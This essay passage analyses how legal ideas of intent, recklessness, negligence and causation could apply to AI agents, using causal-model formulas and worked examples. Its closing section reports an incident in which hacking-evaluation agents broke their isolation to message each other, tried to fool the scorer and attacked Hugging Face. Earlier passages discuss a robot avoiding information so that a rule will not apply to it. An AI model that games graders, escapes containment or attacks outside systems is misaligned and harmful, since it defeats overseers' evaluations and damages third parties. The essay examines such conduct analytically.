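The formula still differs from English law in one respect. The *Woollin* direction requires that the harm was in fact virtually certain and that the defendant appreciated this, whereas the probabilities in Ashton's formula are only the agent's beliefs. If a badly calibrated program gives a harm a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.1, and the harm happens, the program obliquely intended it under the formula but not under the direction.

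### Where to set the threshold

Ashton allows the threshold C to be any number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the formula would classify much recklessness as oblique intent, which was the trial judge's mistake in *Woollin*. A threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 is closer to "virtually certain", but no court has chosen between them.

Lord Bridge argued in *Moloney* that degrees of probability cannot be defined "in precise or scientific terms" across the endless variety of human affairs, so a legal rule equating intention with foresight above a certain degree would be irrational. This objection is strongest for people, who seldom have a numerical probability in mind. Some programs do calculate one, and an investigator could compare it with C. Programs that choose actions without predicting their results may have no such number.

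A fixed number also creates a problem that Lord Bridge did not have to consider. A program that maximises reward while keeping the probability of harm to at most 0.95 will choose a plan with a 0.94 probability of harm if that plan earns the most reward. Engineers should therefore set a much lower limit than the one a court uses to convict.

The court's threshold should come from legislators or judges. Ashton is wary of basing definitions of intent on psychology or ethics when law already exists, partly because such definitions can lack democratic backing. The same worry applies to a company that chooses its own threshold, C. With a higher C, fewer of the harms its products cause count as obliquely intended.

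Whoever sets C must also decide what counts as one action. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian on each trip, and a fleet makes 100,000 trips. No single trip comes near the threshold. But if the action is choosing a policy for the whole fleet, the probability that somebody gets hurt is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99%. The same reasoning would imply that every large bus company obliquely intends injuries. A court could avoid this conclusion by applying the tests to particular trips and treating the fleet's overall record as a question of acceptable risk.

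### The surgeon and the burning house

Suppose a robot surgeon removes a tumour from a patient's throat, knowing that the operation will almost certainly damage the patient's voice. The damage passes both tests, so the robot obliquely intends a serious injury. A human surgeon in the same position would too, but nobody thinks she would be committing a crime.

One response is to narrow the definition of oblique intent. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith proposed in 1990 that people should not be treated as obliquely intending a result that they are acting to avoid. His example was a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. Ashton's formula has a similar exclusion, because the intended result o\* and the side effect ô must involve different variables. If a surgeon intends the patient to live, she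 cannot obliquely intend the patient's death, even if the operation has only a 1% chance of success. In the 2022 version, Ashton also excludes a side effect if the agent was trying to prevent one of its necessary causes.

These exclusions are too narrow because they do not cover the damaged voice, or the child's injuries if the model has separate variables for injury and survival. The 2022 version is also too broad. It excuses the agent that moved the database, because the records could be lost only if the move failed, and the agent was trying to make it succeed. The surgeon and the agent both took an action with a 1% chance of working, but the surgeon's patient would otherwise have died, while the company's records were safe until the agent tried to move them.

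Ashton acknowledges that some cases may be beyond any theory of intent, and points to two ideas that excuse what his definition covers. The doctrine of double effect excuses the damaged voice, usually on the condition that the good end outweighs the harm. It does not excuse the incision, which the surgeon directly intends as a means of reaching the tumour. The defence of necessity can excuse even intentional harm if the alternative was worse.

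An English case from 2000 shows how the two steps fit together. Surgeons wanted to separate conjoined twins. The operation was certain to kill the weaker twin, but without it both would die. Lord Justice Brooke, one of the three Court of Appeal judges who allowed the operation, reasoned that under *Woollin* the surgeons would intend the weaker twin's death, even if they did not want it. He then held that necessity made the operation lawful.

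The current English review also separates the two steps. The Law Commission has left full defences to homicide for a later consultation. Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, expects that consultation in the summer of 2027 and final recommendations in 2028.

A causal model can help with the second step by giving the probability that the patient would have died without surgery and showing whether a gentler operation would have worked. It cannot determine how much injury a given chance of survival justifies, or whether the patient's consent was necessary. The agent's own utilities cannot settle these questions either, because they may favor the harmful act. The plane owner's original utilities were 50 for bombing the plane and 1 for going shopping.

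## Side effects risked or overlooked

A delivery robot that takes a shortcut across a busy square may run into a pedestrian. The robot does not aim to hurt anyone, and an injury is far from certain, so it has neither direct nor oblique intent. It may still be reckless if it ignores a risk it has noticed, or negligent if it fails to notice a risk it should have noticed.

### What the law requires

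The Model Penal Code builds recklessness and negligence from nearly the same elements:

| | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | the actor consciously disregards the risk | the actor should be aware of the risk |
| Risk | substantial and unjustifiable | substantial and unjustifiable |
| Seriousness of the lapse | disregarding the risk is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave | failing to perceive the risk is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take |

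The "gross deviation" requirement makes negligence harder to prove in a criminal trial than in a civil claim, where an ordinary lack of reasonable care is enough.

The harm must also fall within the risk. Section 2.03(3) of the Code, which Open Casebook reprints, makes exceptions if only the victim differs from the person in danger, or if the harm is of the same kind as the one risked and not too remote. Suppose the robot's model predicts only collisions, but a weak manhole cover gives way under the robot, which falls and cuts a power cable. Predicting that it might hit someone does not make the robot reckless about the power cut.

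English law also now requires awareness for recklessness. Under an earlier decision, *Caldwell*, a person could be reckless for creating an obvious risk without giving it any thought. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers outside a shop, thrown them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread and caused over £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions. According to the *Law Gazette*'s summary, they thought it neither moral nor just to convict a defendant because someone else would have seen the danger. In cases of criminal damage, a person is now reckless about a result if he is "aware of a risk that it will occur" and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

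The English definition does not require a substantial risk or a gross deviation. Australia's federal definition, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness, falls in between, since it requires a substantial risk but not a gross deviation. A robot that knowingly takes a very small risk for no good reason could therefore meet the English definition but not the other two.

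All three definitions leave open which risks are justified. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, describes a sliding scale on which the less likely a harm is, the more serious it must be before the criminal law forbids people to risk it. Benefits to society also count, so the dangers of dynamite may be acceptable for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. Robinson complains that the Code defines when a particular person is culpable for disregarding or failing to notice a prohibited risk, but never defines which risks are prohibited. An acquittal therefore does not show whether other people may take the same risk. This is a serious gap for engineers, who must decide in advance which routes a whole fleet of robots may use.

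### Whose probabilities to use

In a causal model, recklessness and negligence both depend on the total probability of the settings in which the action leads to the harm. Recklessness uses the probabilities in the agent's subjective model, and negligence uses those in a reasonable observer's. Suppose the robot's model gives the shortcut a 1% risk of injuring someone, while a reasonable model gives it 8%, perhaps because the robot's map is out of date and leaves out a new school beside the square.

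Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples where it seems wrong to judge blame by the agent's own probabilities. A driver who has drunk several beers believes that he is unlikely to have an accident, and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor honestly believes that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition, because he was too lazy to read its warning. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning.

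The law distinguishes these two cases. Under section 2.08 of the Code, someone who is unaware of a risk only because he chose to get drunk can still be found reckless. In effect, the court replaces his subjective model with the one he would have had when sober. The Code has no such rule for laziness, so the doctor was at most negligent unless he suspected the danger.

### A degree of blameworthiness

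Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn these comparisons into a number. Suppose an agent took action a and could have taken a′ instead. We first calculate how much a raised the probability of the harm:

δ = max(0, Pr(harm given a) − Pr(harm given a′))

We then reduce this number if a′ would have cost the agent more. If c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

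δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Costs can include time, effort, danger and emotional strain. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes costs matter less. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest score. The score accounts for costs because of cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so few people would blame him for not doing so, even though his inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1.

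Suppose N = 100 and the robot has a safer route that costs 10 more than the shortcut and has a 0.5% risk of injury. The cost factor is (100 − 10)/100 = 0.9.

| Model | Risk of the shortcut | Added risk | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | 1% | 0.005 | 0.0045 |
| A reasonable observer's | 8% | 0.075 | 0.0675 |

Cancelling the delivery would remove the risk, but if it cost 60 more than the shortcut, the score relative to that option would be only 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032. The safer route would therefore still determine the robot's blameworthiness.

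The score of 0.0045 is evidence about recklessness and suggests that the robot knowingly accepted only a small extra risk. The second score, 15 times as high, is evidence about negligence because the robot's model left out most of the danger. If the model had given the shortcut an 8% risk, the higher score would have been evidence of recklessness instead.

Neither score is enough to establish fault, partly because the formula ignores how serious the harm is. The robot would get the same scores whether the danger were a bruised ankle or a death. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a formula that includes severity. Under that formula, conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the benefit of taking the risk. For the robot, P is the added risk and B is the 10 units the shortcut saves.

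If an injury counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the robot's own model gives an expected loss of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, which is less than 10, so the shortcut looked justified. A reasonable model gives 75, which makes the shortcut unjustified. The robot was therefore negligent if missing the risk was a gross deviation from reasonable care. If an injury counts as 5,000, the robot's own model gives 25, so the robot took a risk that was unjustified even by its own estimates. An American court would then have to decide whether a 1% risk was "substantial", but an English court would not.

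*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula and that developers may argue AI's benefits outweigh even large risks. But the relevant benefit here is that of taking the shortcut instead of the safer route. The robot could have delivered the parcel either way, so the general usefulness of delivery robots does not justify the shortcut.

The choice of N raises a similar problem. If the only options are the shortcut, which costs nothing, and the safer route, which costs 10, N could be as low as 11. The cost factor would then be 1/11, and the score under the reasonable model would fall from 0.0675 to about 0.007. A manufacturer would prefer the lower figure. The costs also come from the agent's own utility function, so a robot designed to assign a high cost to delay would seem less blameworthy for rushing. A court should use costs that society recognises, just as it uses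 society's view of which risks are justified.

Even an agent that estimates probabilities accurately can take too much risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers how cautious or daring AI agents should be, and concludes that no general rule determines when an agent's attitude to risk is so unreasonable that its developers are reckless. Every car journey puts other people in some danger, but we consider most journeys reasonable.

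### Blame when several agents act

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness score can be too low when several agents cause the same harm. If each of the two trading agents is certain that the other will sell enough shares to breach the bank's limit, neither makes a breach more likely, so both score 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result about overfishing "disconcerting", and suggest treating the group as a single agent and then dividing the blame among its members.

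They recommend dividing it using the earlier work of Chockler and Halpern, who define blame as the expected *degree of responsibility*, which measures how close an action came to making the difference. We calculate the degree in every setting the agent considers possible, multiply each by the probability of that setting, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0. If each thinks all the rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

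A trading agent that is certain the other agent will sell has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in every setting, so its blame is 1/2. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance the other agent will sell, its blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, because it would be solely responsible if the other agent did not sell. Its blameworthiness under the later definition would be 0.2.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish three sets of beliefs that we could use for this calculation: those the agent had before acting, those it should have had, and those it had afterwards. They note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant. The third set can mislead investigators if the software keeps learning. After an accident, the robot may rate the shortcut as much more dangerous than it did before, so investigators need a copy of its model from when it chose the route.

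In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Sander Beckers objects to parts of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach and of an earlier one by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He assumes an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly. Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, which also depends on harm and cost.

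Braham and van Hees hold agents responsible for failing to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers gives the counterexample of an assassin who can turn on a switch that guarantees a bomb will explode. The assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on another switch, which would also set it off. If the colleague does, leaving the assassin's switch off would be a cause of the explosion, because one of the detonators works only when that switch is off. The assassin therefore has a 40% chance of causing the explosion if he turns his switch on and a 60% chance if he leaves it off. Braham and van Hees's rule would clear him for turning it on, even though doing so raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

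Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome. An agent meets his condition on beliefs if it believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely. It also meets the condition if it believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. This second rule covers the trading agents. Each could have avoided causing the breach by not selling, so each is responsible even if it believed the breach was certain to happen anyway.

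Beckers also rejects the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. Suppose that, in the example of the man who loads a gun that nobody fires, the third man shoots the prisoner only because the second does not. Under the modified definition, loading the unused gun is then part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if the gun had been empty and the second man had tried to fire it.

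Beckers instead uses a version of the NESS test. An event causes an outcome if a chain of NESS links connects them and some alternative to the event would not have caused the outcome through the same chain or part of it. The second condition prevents some odd results. If the cleanup agent had sent no command, the migration agent would have deleted the database. The NESS test alone would then count the cleanup agent's inaction as a cause of the loss, because it left the database in place for the migration agent to delete. Beckers's definition would not, because sending the command would have caused the loss through part of the same chain.

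His *degree* of responsibility is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is the weight given to the second increase. The three measures give quite different results for our examples. The figures for the robot use the reasonable model and assume that any injury on one route would not have happened on the other.

| Measure | Robot's shortcut | Trading agent certain that the other will sell |
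|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0.0675 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Beckers's degree of responsibility | 0.075 + 0.075α | α |

Only the first measure accounts for the higher cost of the safer route, so it is the closest to the legal question of whether the robot's risk was justified. It works worst of the three for the trading agents. Beckers's measure avoids giving them 0, but their scores depend entirely on α, which he does not specify.

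### What a reasonable model is for a machine

A robot may detect a child whom no human driver could see behind a parked car, yet fail to predict that a child may follow a ball rolling into the road. It is unclear whether its "reasonable model" should be that of a person, an average robot or a good robot.

According to the commentary on the Model Penal Code, which Robinson quotes, a jury deciding what a reasonable person would have noticed "in the actor's situation" should take into account that the actor was blind or had just had a heart attack, but not that he was unintelligent or had a bad temper. By analogy, a court might excuse a robot that missed something because a stone had just broken its camera, but not one that missed it because its software was bad at predicting what children do. A robot that never had a suitable camera is a harder case, though whoever sent it into a crowded square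 may have been negligent even if the robot was not.

Some legal scholars would set a higher standard for machines that can detect more than people can. *Operational Agency* cites Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's argument that an algorithm's capacity to process information should determine what its operator ought to foresee, and Andrew Selbst's argument that foreseeability should include what the algorithm can predict. On this view, a robot that could have detected the child should have done so, even if no person could have.

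However, a company could lower the standard by building a less perceptive robot. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies a similar problem with holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. Well-resourced companies might stop building specialised agents and leave the work to companies that would build worse ones. A minimum standard would reduce the incentive to build less perceptive robots. The robot would have to notice at least what a careful person would, and anything more that its equipment allowed.

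Industry custom should not set the minimum standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owner fell short of its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not carry one. Similarly, it would not be enough for a manufacturer to show that its competitors' robots also used old maps.

*Governing AI Agents* also questions whether foreseeability is a suitable requirement when agents behave so unpredictably. But a harm can be foreseeable in general even if nobody can predict when it will happen. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes this argument about lawyers who file court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. It concludes that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk because they result from a calculable effect of the system's design and input. A lawyer can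 therefore know that all the citations need checking without knowing which are false. As researchers document more ways that AI agents fail, fewer failures will count as unforeseeable.

*Acting with AI* (2026) avoids the need for a reasonable model of the world by proposing a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers. A system meets the standard if its design enforces the planning norms that people follow when they work together. Features that do this include checks on whether an action respects the user's constraints, requests for confirmation, and logs of when the agent drifted from its task. One of the motivating examples is an agent that allegedly committed its user to a large sponsorship payment.

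An auditor can check for such features more easily than a jury can imagine a reasonable robot. They are most useful when the harm comes from misunderstanding or exceeding the user's wishes. They would not help much with the shortcut, because the customer might confirm the faster route when neither the customer nor the robot had information about the school. The standard could therefore supplement but not replace a test of what the system should have foreseen.

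### Risks the system cannot represent

If recklessness requires awareness of the risk, a developer might protect a system from a finding of recklessness by training it never to represent that risk. A robot with no variable for pedestrians cannot consciously disregard a danger to them. It resembles the boys in *R v G*, who did not realise that their fire might spread.

The question is harder for model-free systems, which do not explicitly predict the results of their actions. Suppose designers penalised a robot for collisions during training, and it learned to give the shortcut a low value. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether such training can give an agent something like a belief about what its actions bring about, but raises the concern that this stretches the idea of belief too far, because an agent without a model does not know whether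 an outcome is possible. The low value is also ambiguous, since it might reflect collisions or traffic. It would be weak evidence of recklessness unless investigators could show that the value changed specifically when people were present.

To close the loophole, a court could borrow from the Code's rule about drunkenness and judge the robot by the model it would have had if nobody had removed the risk from its training. But the rule is fair to the drunk driver because he chose to drink, and the robot did not choose its training. The analogy is therefore a better reason to call the developer reckless than to call the robot reckless.

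The robot can still be negligent even if it did not represent the risk. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a test from product liability that a court could borrow. To prove that a design was defective, a claimant must show that the manufacturer could have used a safer alternative that was practical and affordable. If a similar robot that recognises pedestrians would have been practical, the missing variable is evidence of poor design.

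### Wilful blindness

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. A courier who strongly suspects that a briefcase contains drugs cannot avoid this rule by refusing to open it.

A machine can also avoid information that would restrict it. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to cross the square if its side camera shows people there. The robot's model gives a 90% probability that people are present, but the robot leaves the camera off and crosses. Using the camera has no drawback in itself and would help the robot steer around anyone in its way. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse such information unless having it would bring a penalty or restriction. Investigators could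 therefore remove the rule and run the robot again. If the robot now turns on the camera, it probably left the camera off earlier to avoid the rule.

Under the Code's wording, the 90% estimate alone is enough for the robot to count as knowing that people were there, whatever its reason for not looking. With a 30% estimate, it would probably not count as knowing, but crossing could still be reckless. Looking first would have reduced the risk without adding any burden, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would not reduce the robot's blameworthiness at all.

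A person who relies on a machine can also be wilfully blind. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether, when someone hands a controversial decision to an AI system to avoid responsibility, we should examine the person's mental state or the system's, and leaves the question open. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) examines the mental state of a company that uses AI. It imagines that each of the company's AI pipelines has a certificate scoring its reliability on a given subject. The company is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a reliable pipeline that would reveal the truth, reckless if it uses a pipeline whose score it knows is dangerously low, and negligent if it has no reasonable system for maintaining standards.

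These definitions would give courts something to look for in a company's records, though "dangerously low" is no more precise than "substantial". They also give companies a reason not to test a pipeline, because a company without a certificate has no low score to disregard. A court would then have to find out why the company had not run the test. If it never thought of testing, it was negligent, but if it expected a bad result and didn't want to see it, it is in much the same position as the courier.

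## Finding intent and cause in a real system

In the plane bombing example, we knew the causal graph, the owner's beliefs and the owner's utilities because we made them up. After a real accident, investigators have to infer these from the software, the logs and the harm. But unlike detectives who investigate people, they can often run the software again and change one thing at a time.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and watching what changes

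*The Reasons that Agents Act* adds a behavioural test to its subjective definition of intent. Investigators guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. The verdicts on the plane owner are the same as before, since guaranteeing the payout would stop the bombing and guaranteeing the deaths would not. But the test doesn't require knowing what the agent believes or values, so we no longer need to know that the payout was worth 100 to the owner and the deaths −50.

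The paper proves that the test always agrees with the subjective definition if the agent meets two conditions. First, the agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses the best available policy after any intervention. Second, it must switch from its original policy whenever the alternative is at least as good.

The proof relies on the guarantee fixing outcomes at the values the original policy would have produced, which leaves that policy worth as much as before. If an optimal agent switches, the alternative must now be at least as good, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if the agent subjectively intends the outcome, the guarantee makes the alternative at least as good. An optimal agent will switch if the alternative is better, and the second condition makes it switch if the two are tied.

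Ties can easily occur in practice. Suppose we guarantee that a user of the video recommender will watch whatever it shows. All recommendations are then equally good, so the program might keep showing addictive content just because switching wouldn't improve its result, and the test would miss its intention. A program might also behave as before because it never encountered such a guarantee in training.

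The test can also find intention where most people would see none. A thermostat stops heating a room that is certain to stay warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. *The Reasons that Agents Act* accepts that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and considers the test more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

### Early demonstrations on a game and a chatbot

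The paper, published in 2024, applies the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin in front of a program trained on this version, the program still headed for the end of the level. The coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. In the standard game, both programs would run to the right and collect the coin, so a record of their play would not show which one intended to get it.

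The verdict on the first program is less certain than that on the second. A strict test would require investigators to guarantee every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible according to the paper. A program that intended to get coins but had learned only one way of getting them might also have behaved like the first one.

The other demonstrations use GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The paper argues that GPT-4 is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to changes in its prompt across many kinds of task. In one, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

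In another demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if they had suggested an apple. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" and, once they had said it, towards "banana". It therefore intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

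In the last, more troubling demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate hazardous instructions from French, and it did. When the user made the same request but claimed to know the procedure already, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so by the test it had intended to give the user that knowledge.

The paper offers two readings. The test may have given a misleading result because GPT-4 didn't recognise what the French text described until the user named it in English. On this reading, GPT-4 resembles Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start but put being helpful ahead of avoiding harm until the extra sentence changed its priorities. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user the procedure.

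To help explain the refusal, investigators could add a control sentence that names the hazardous procedure without claiming that the user knows it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name alone would be enough to explain the change, and the test would no longer be evidence of intent. The control would not show whether GPT-4 had understood the French text. Even if it had, the user's new knowledge might have been a foreseen side effect of trying to be helpful, and so obliquely rather than directly intended.

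The GPT-4 demonstrations are individual exchanges, and the paper gives no rates over repeated trials. Small differences in wording can also change a language model's answer. To produce evidence for court, investigators would have to repeat each version many times and include controls that change the wording without guaranteeing any outcome.

### Measuring how far a system steered towards a harm

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, asks how much a system did to bring about a harm, compared with what it could have done. The method uses a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. From this, a computer calculates three probabilities of the harm: the highest that any permitted policy could produce (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the system's own policy produces (P_own). It then calculates two scores:

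- Agency = P_max − P_min
- Intention quotient = (P_own − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a car could make the probability of a collision anything from 0.1 to 0.6, and its policy makes the probability 0.5. Its agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and its intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. A high quotient means little when agency is low, because the car could hardly have changed the result. The average over a whole journey therefore gives more weight to moments with higher agency.

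Cano Córdoba tests the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. The car's quotient in the original scenario is 0.73, but its agency is only 0.18, too low for a verdict. The computer then generates similar scenarios by changing the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. It stops when average agency reaches 0.5 and the quotient is either at least 0.75 (evidence of intent) or at most 0.25 (evidence against it), or after 100 scenarios if those conditions aren't met.

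| Driving program | Intention quotient | Agency | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to hit the pedestrian if it can | 0.86 | 0.52 | 21 | evidence of intent |
| Reckless, ignores the pedestrian | 0.53 | 0.64 | 100 | undecided |
| Cautious | 0.14 | 0.50 | 26 | evidence against intent |

The scores match how Cano Córdoba designed the three programs, but he wrote both the programs and the accident himself to illustrate the method. He suggests that courts could adjust the thresholds to the standard of proof, with stricter thresholds for criminal cases.

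The more serious problem is that the quotient measures how probable a system's actions made a harm, but not why the system chose them. If the plane owner's bomb is sure to work, planting it gives the deaths the highest possible probability, so their quotient is 1, the same as for the payout, even though the deaths are only a side effect. Cano Córdoba acknowledges a related weakness. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 would show evidence of intentional speeding even though it was trying to obey the limit. The quotient seems most useful for finding harms that deserve investigation. The behavioural test could then help establish whether the system was aiming at them.

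Samuel Judson and colleagues examine a car's decision program more directly by translating it into a logical formula. An investigator can then use an automated solver to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the car would have waited if another car had been signalling differently. The answer covers every case that fits the question, whereas reruns cover only a sample. However, the investigator has to think of the right questions, and the program has to be simple enough for the solver to analyse.

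*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring a system's general capacity for intentional behaviour before anything goes wrong. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks without being told to), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score determines the system's level, also from 0 to 4, and higher levels call for closer human supervision. Level 4 starts at an average of 3.6. The paper's only example, a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant, averages about 3.0, which puts it at level 3.

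Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal and have not yet validated it. The test would not show a court whether a system intended a particular harm. A system can also have a high average while lacking a quality the law requires. One that scores 4 on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, has an average of 3.2 and is also at level 3. Under Ashton's definitions, however, it cannot intend a result it cannot foresee. The separate scores would be more useful to a court than the average.

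### The probability that an action was necessary

A court also needs proof that the system's action caused the harm. Suppose a maintenance agent installs an update and the company's website then fails. Engineers run many simulations, and the site fails in 30% of runs with the update and 10% of runs without it. The court needs to know how likely it is that the site would have stayed up if the agent had not installed the update.

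Judea Pearl calls this the *probability of necessity*. To calculate it, we divide the possible settings into four types:

| Type of setting | With the update | Without the update | Share of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site fails either way | fails | fails | a |
| The update breaks the site | fails | stays up | b |
| The update saves the site | stays up | fails | c |
| The site is safe either way | stays up | stays up | d |

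The simulations give a + b = 0.3 and a + c = 0.1. The agent installed the update and the site failed, so the real setting is one of the first two types. The update was necessary for the failure only in the second type, so the probability of necessity is b/(a + b), or b/0.3.

We can't determine b exactly, because no single run shows what happens both with and without the update. But a can't be more than 0.1, so b is at least 0.2 and the probability of necessity is at least 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. If the update prevents every failure that happens without it, then a = 0, b = 0.3 and the probability is 1. The probability of necessity is therefore between 0.67 and 1. If we know that the update never prevents a failure, then c = 0 and the probability is 0.67.

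A civil court asks whether something is more likely than not, so 0.67 is enough. As a rule of thumb, the lower limit exceeds one half whenever the action more than doubles the risk. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not assign a number to this standard, but a chance of up to one in three that the site would have failed anyway seems too high to meet it.

Sometimes the upper limit on the probability of necessity matters more than the lower one. If the site fails in 90% of runs with the update and 60% without it, then a, the share of runs that fail either way, must be at least 0.5, because the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The probability of necessity then lies between 0.33 and 0.44, which is too low even for a civil court, where the standard is more than 0.5.

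These calculations assume the comparison is *unconfounded*, meaning nothing else affects both whether the agent acts and whether the harm follows. If the agent mostly installs updates on servers that already have problems, updating will look more dangerous in ordinary operating records than it is. Engineers can avoid this in simulation by choosing at random which runs get the update.

Logs can narrow the limits by showing which type of setting actually occurred. Suppose a power cut always brings the site down, and without the update nothing else does. If the log shows that the power stayed on, the update was certainly necessary for the failure. If the log shows a power cut, the update was not necessary.

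Engineers can learn more by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its apparently random choices. If they rerun the program with the same seed and change only the agent's action, the rest of the setting stays the same, as a counterfactual requires. If they do this for 300 simulated failures and the site stays up in 240 of the reruns, the probability of necessity is about 0.8. If they have the seed from the real incident and nothing else was random, one rerun is enough to show whether the site would have stayed up had the agent acted differently.

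In practice, a system usually has other sources of chance, and some of them, such as customers and other companies' servers, have no seed that engineers can set. Changing the agent's action may also change the order in which the program uses its random numbers, so engineers should give each source of chance in the program its own seed. The probability of necessity is a version of the but-for test, so it fails in the same way for the two trading agents that breached the bank's limit, giving each sale a probability of 0.

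### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of its models' hacking abilities. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

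Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. They kept going because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. This was a problem for many of them, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

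In effect, the agents went through an accidental version of the behavioural test. They already had the flags but attacked Hugging Face anyway about two days later. Getting the flags was therefore not their reason for the attack, which supports METR's conclusion that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

On this evidence, the intrusion looks like a means and not a side effect. In the agents' subjective model, breaking in could reveal how the scorer worked, and knowing this could help them pass. If they had been guaranteed this information, they would have lost their main reason for breaking in. They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check how they had obtained their flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they had calculated. But intent depends on the agent's own beliefs, so this mistake does not remove it, just as a bomber who doesn't know his explosives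 are fake still intends an explosion.

One agent's behaviour gives some further support to the idea that the intrusion was only a means to an end. The agent had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget or stopped for some other reason.

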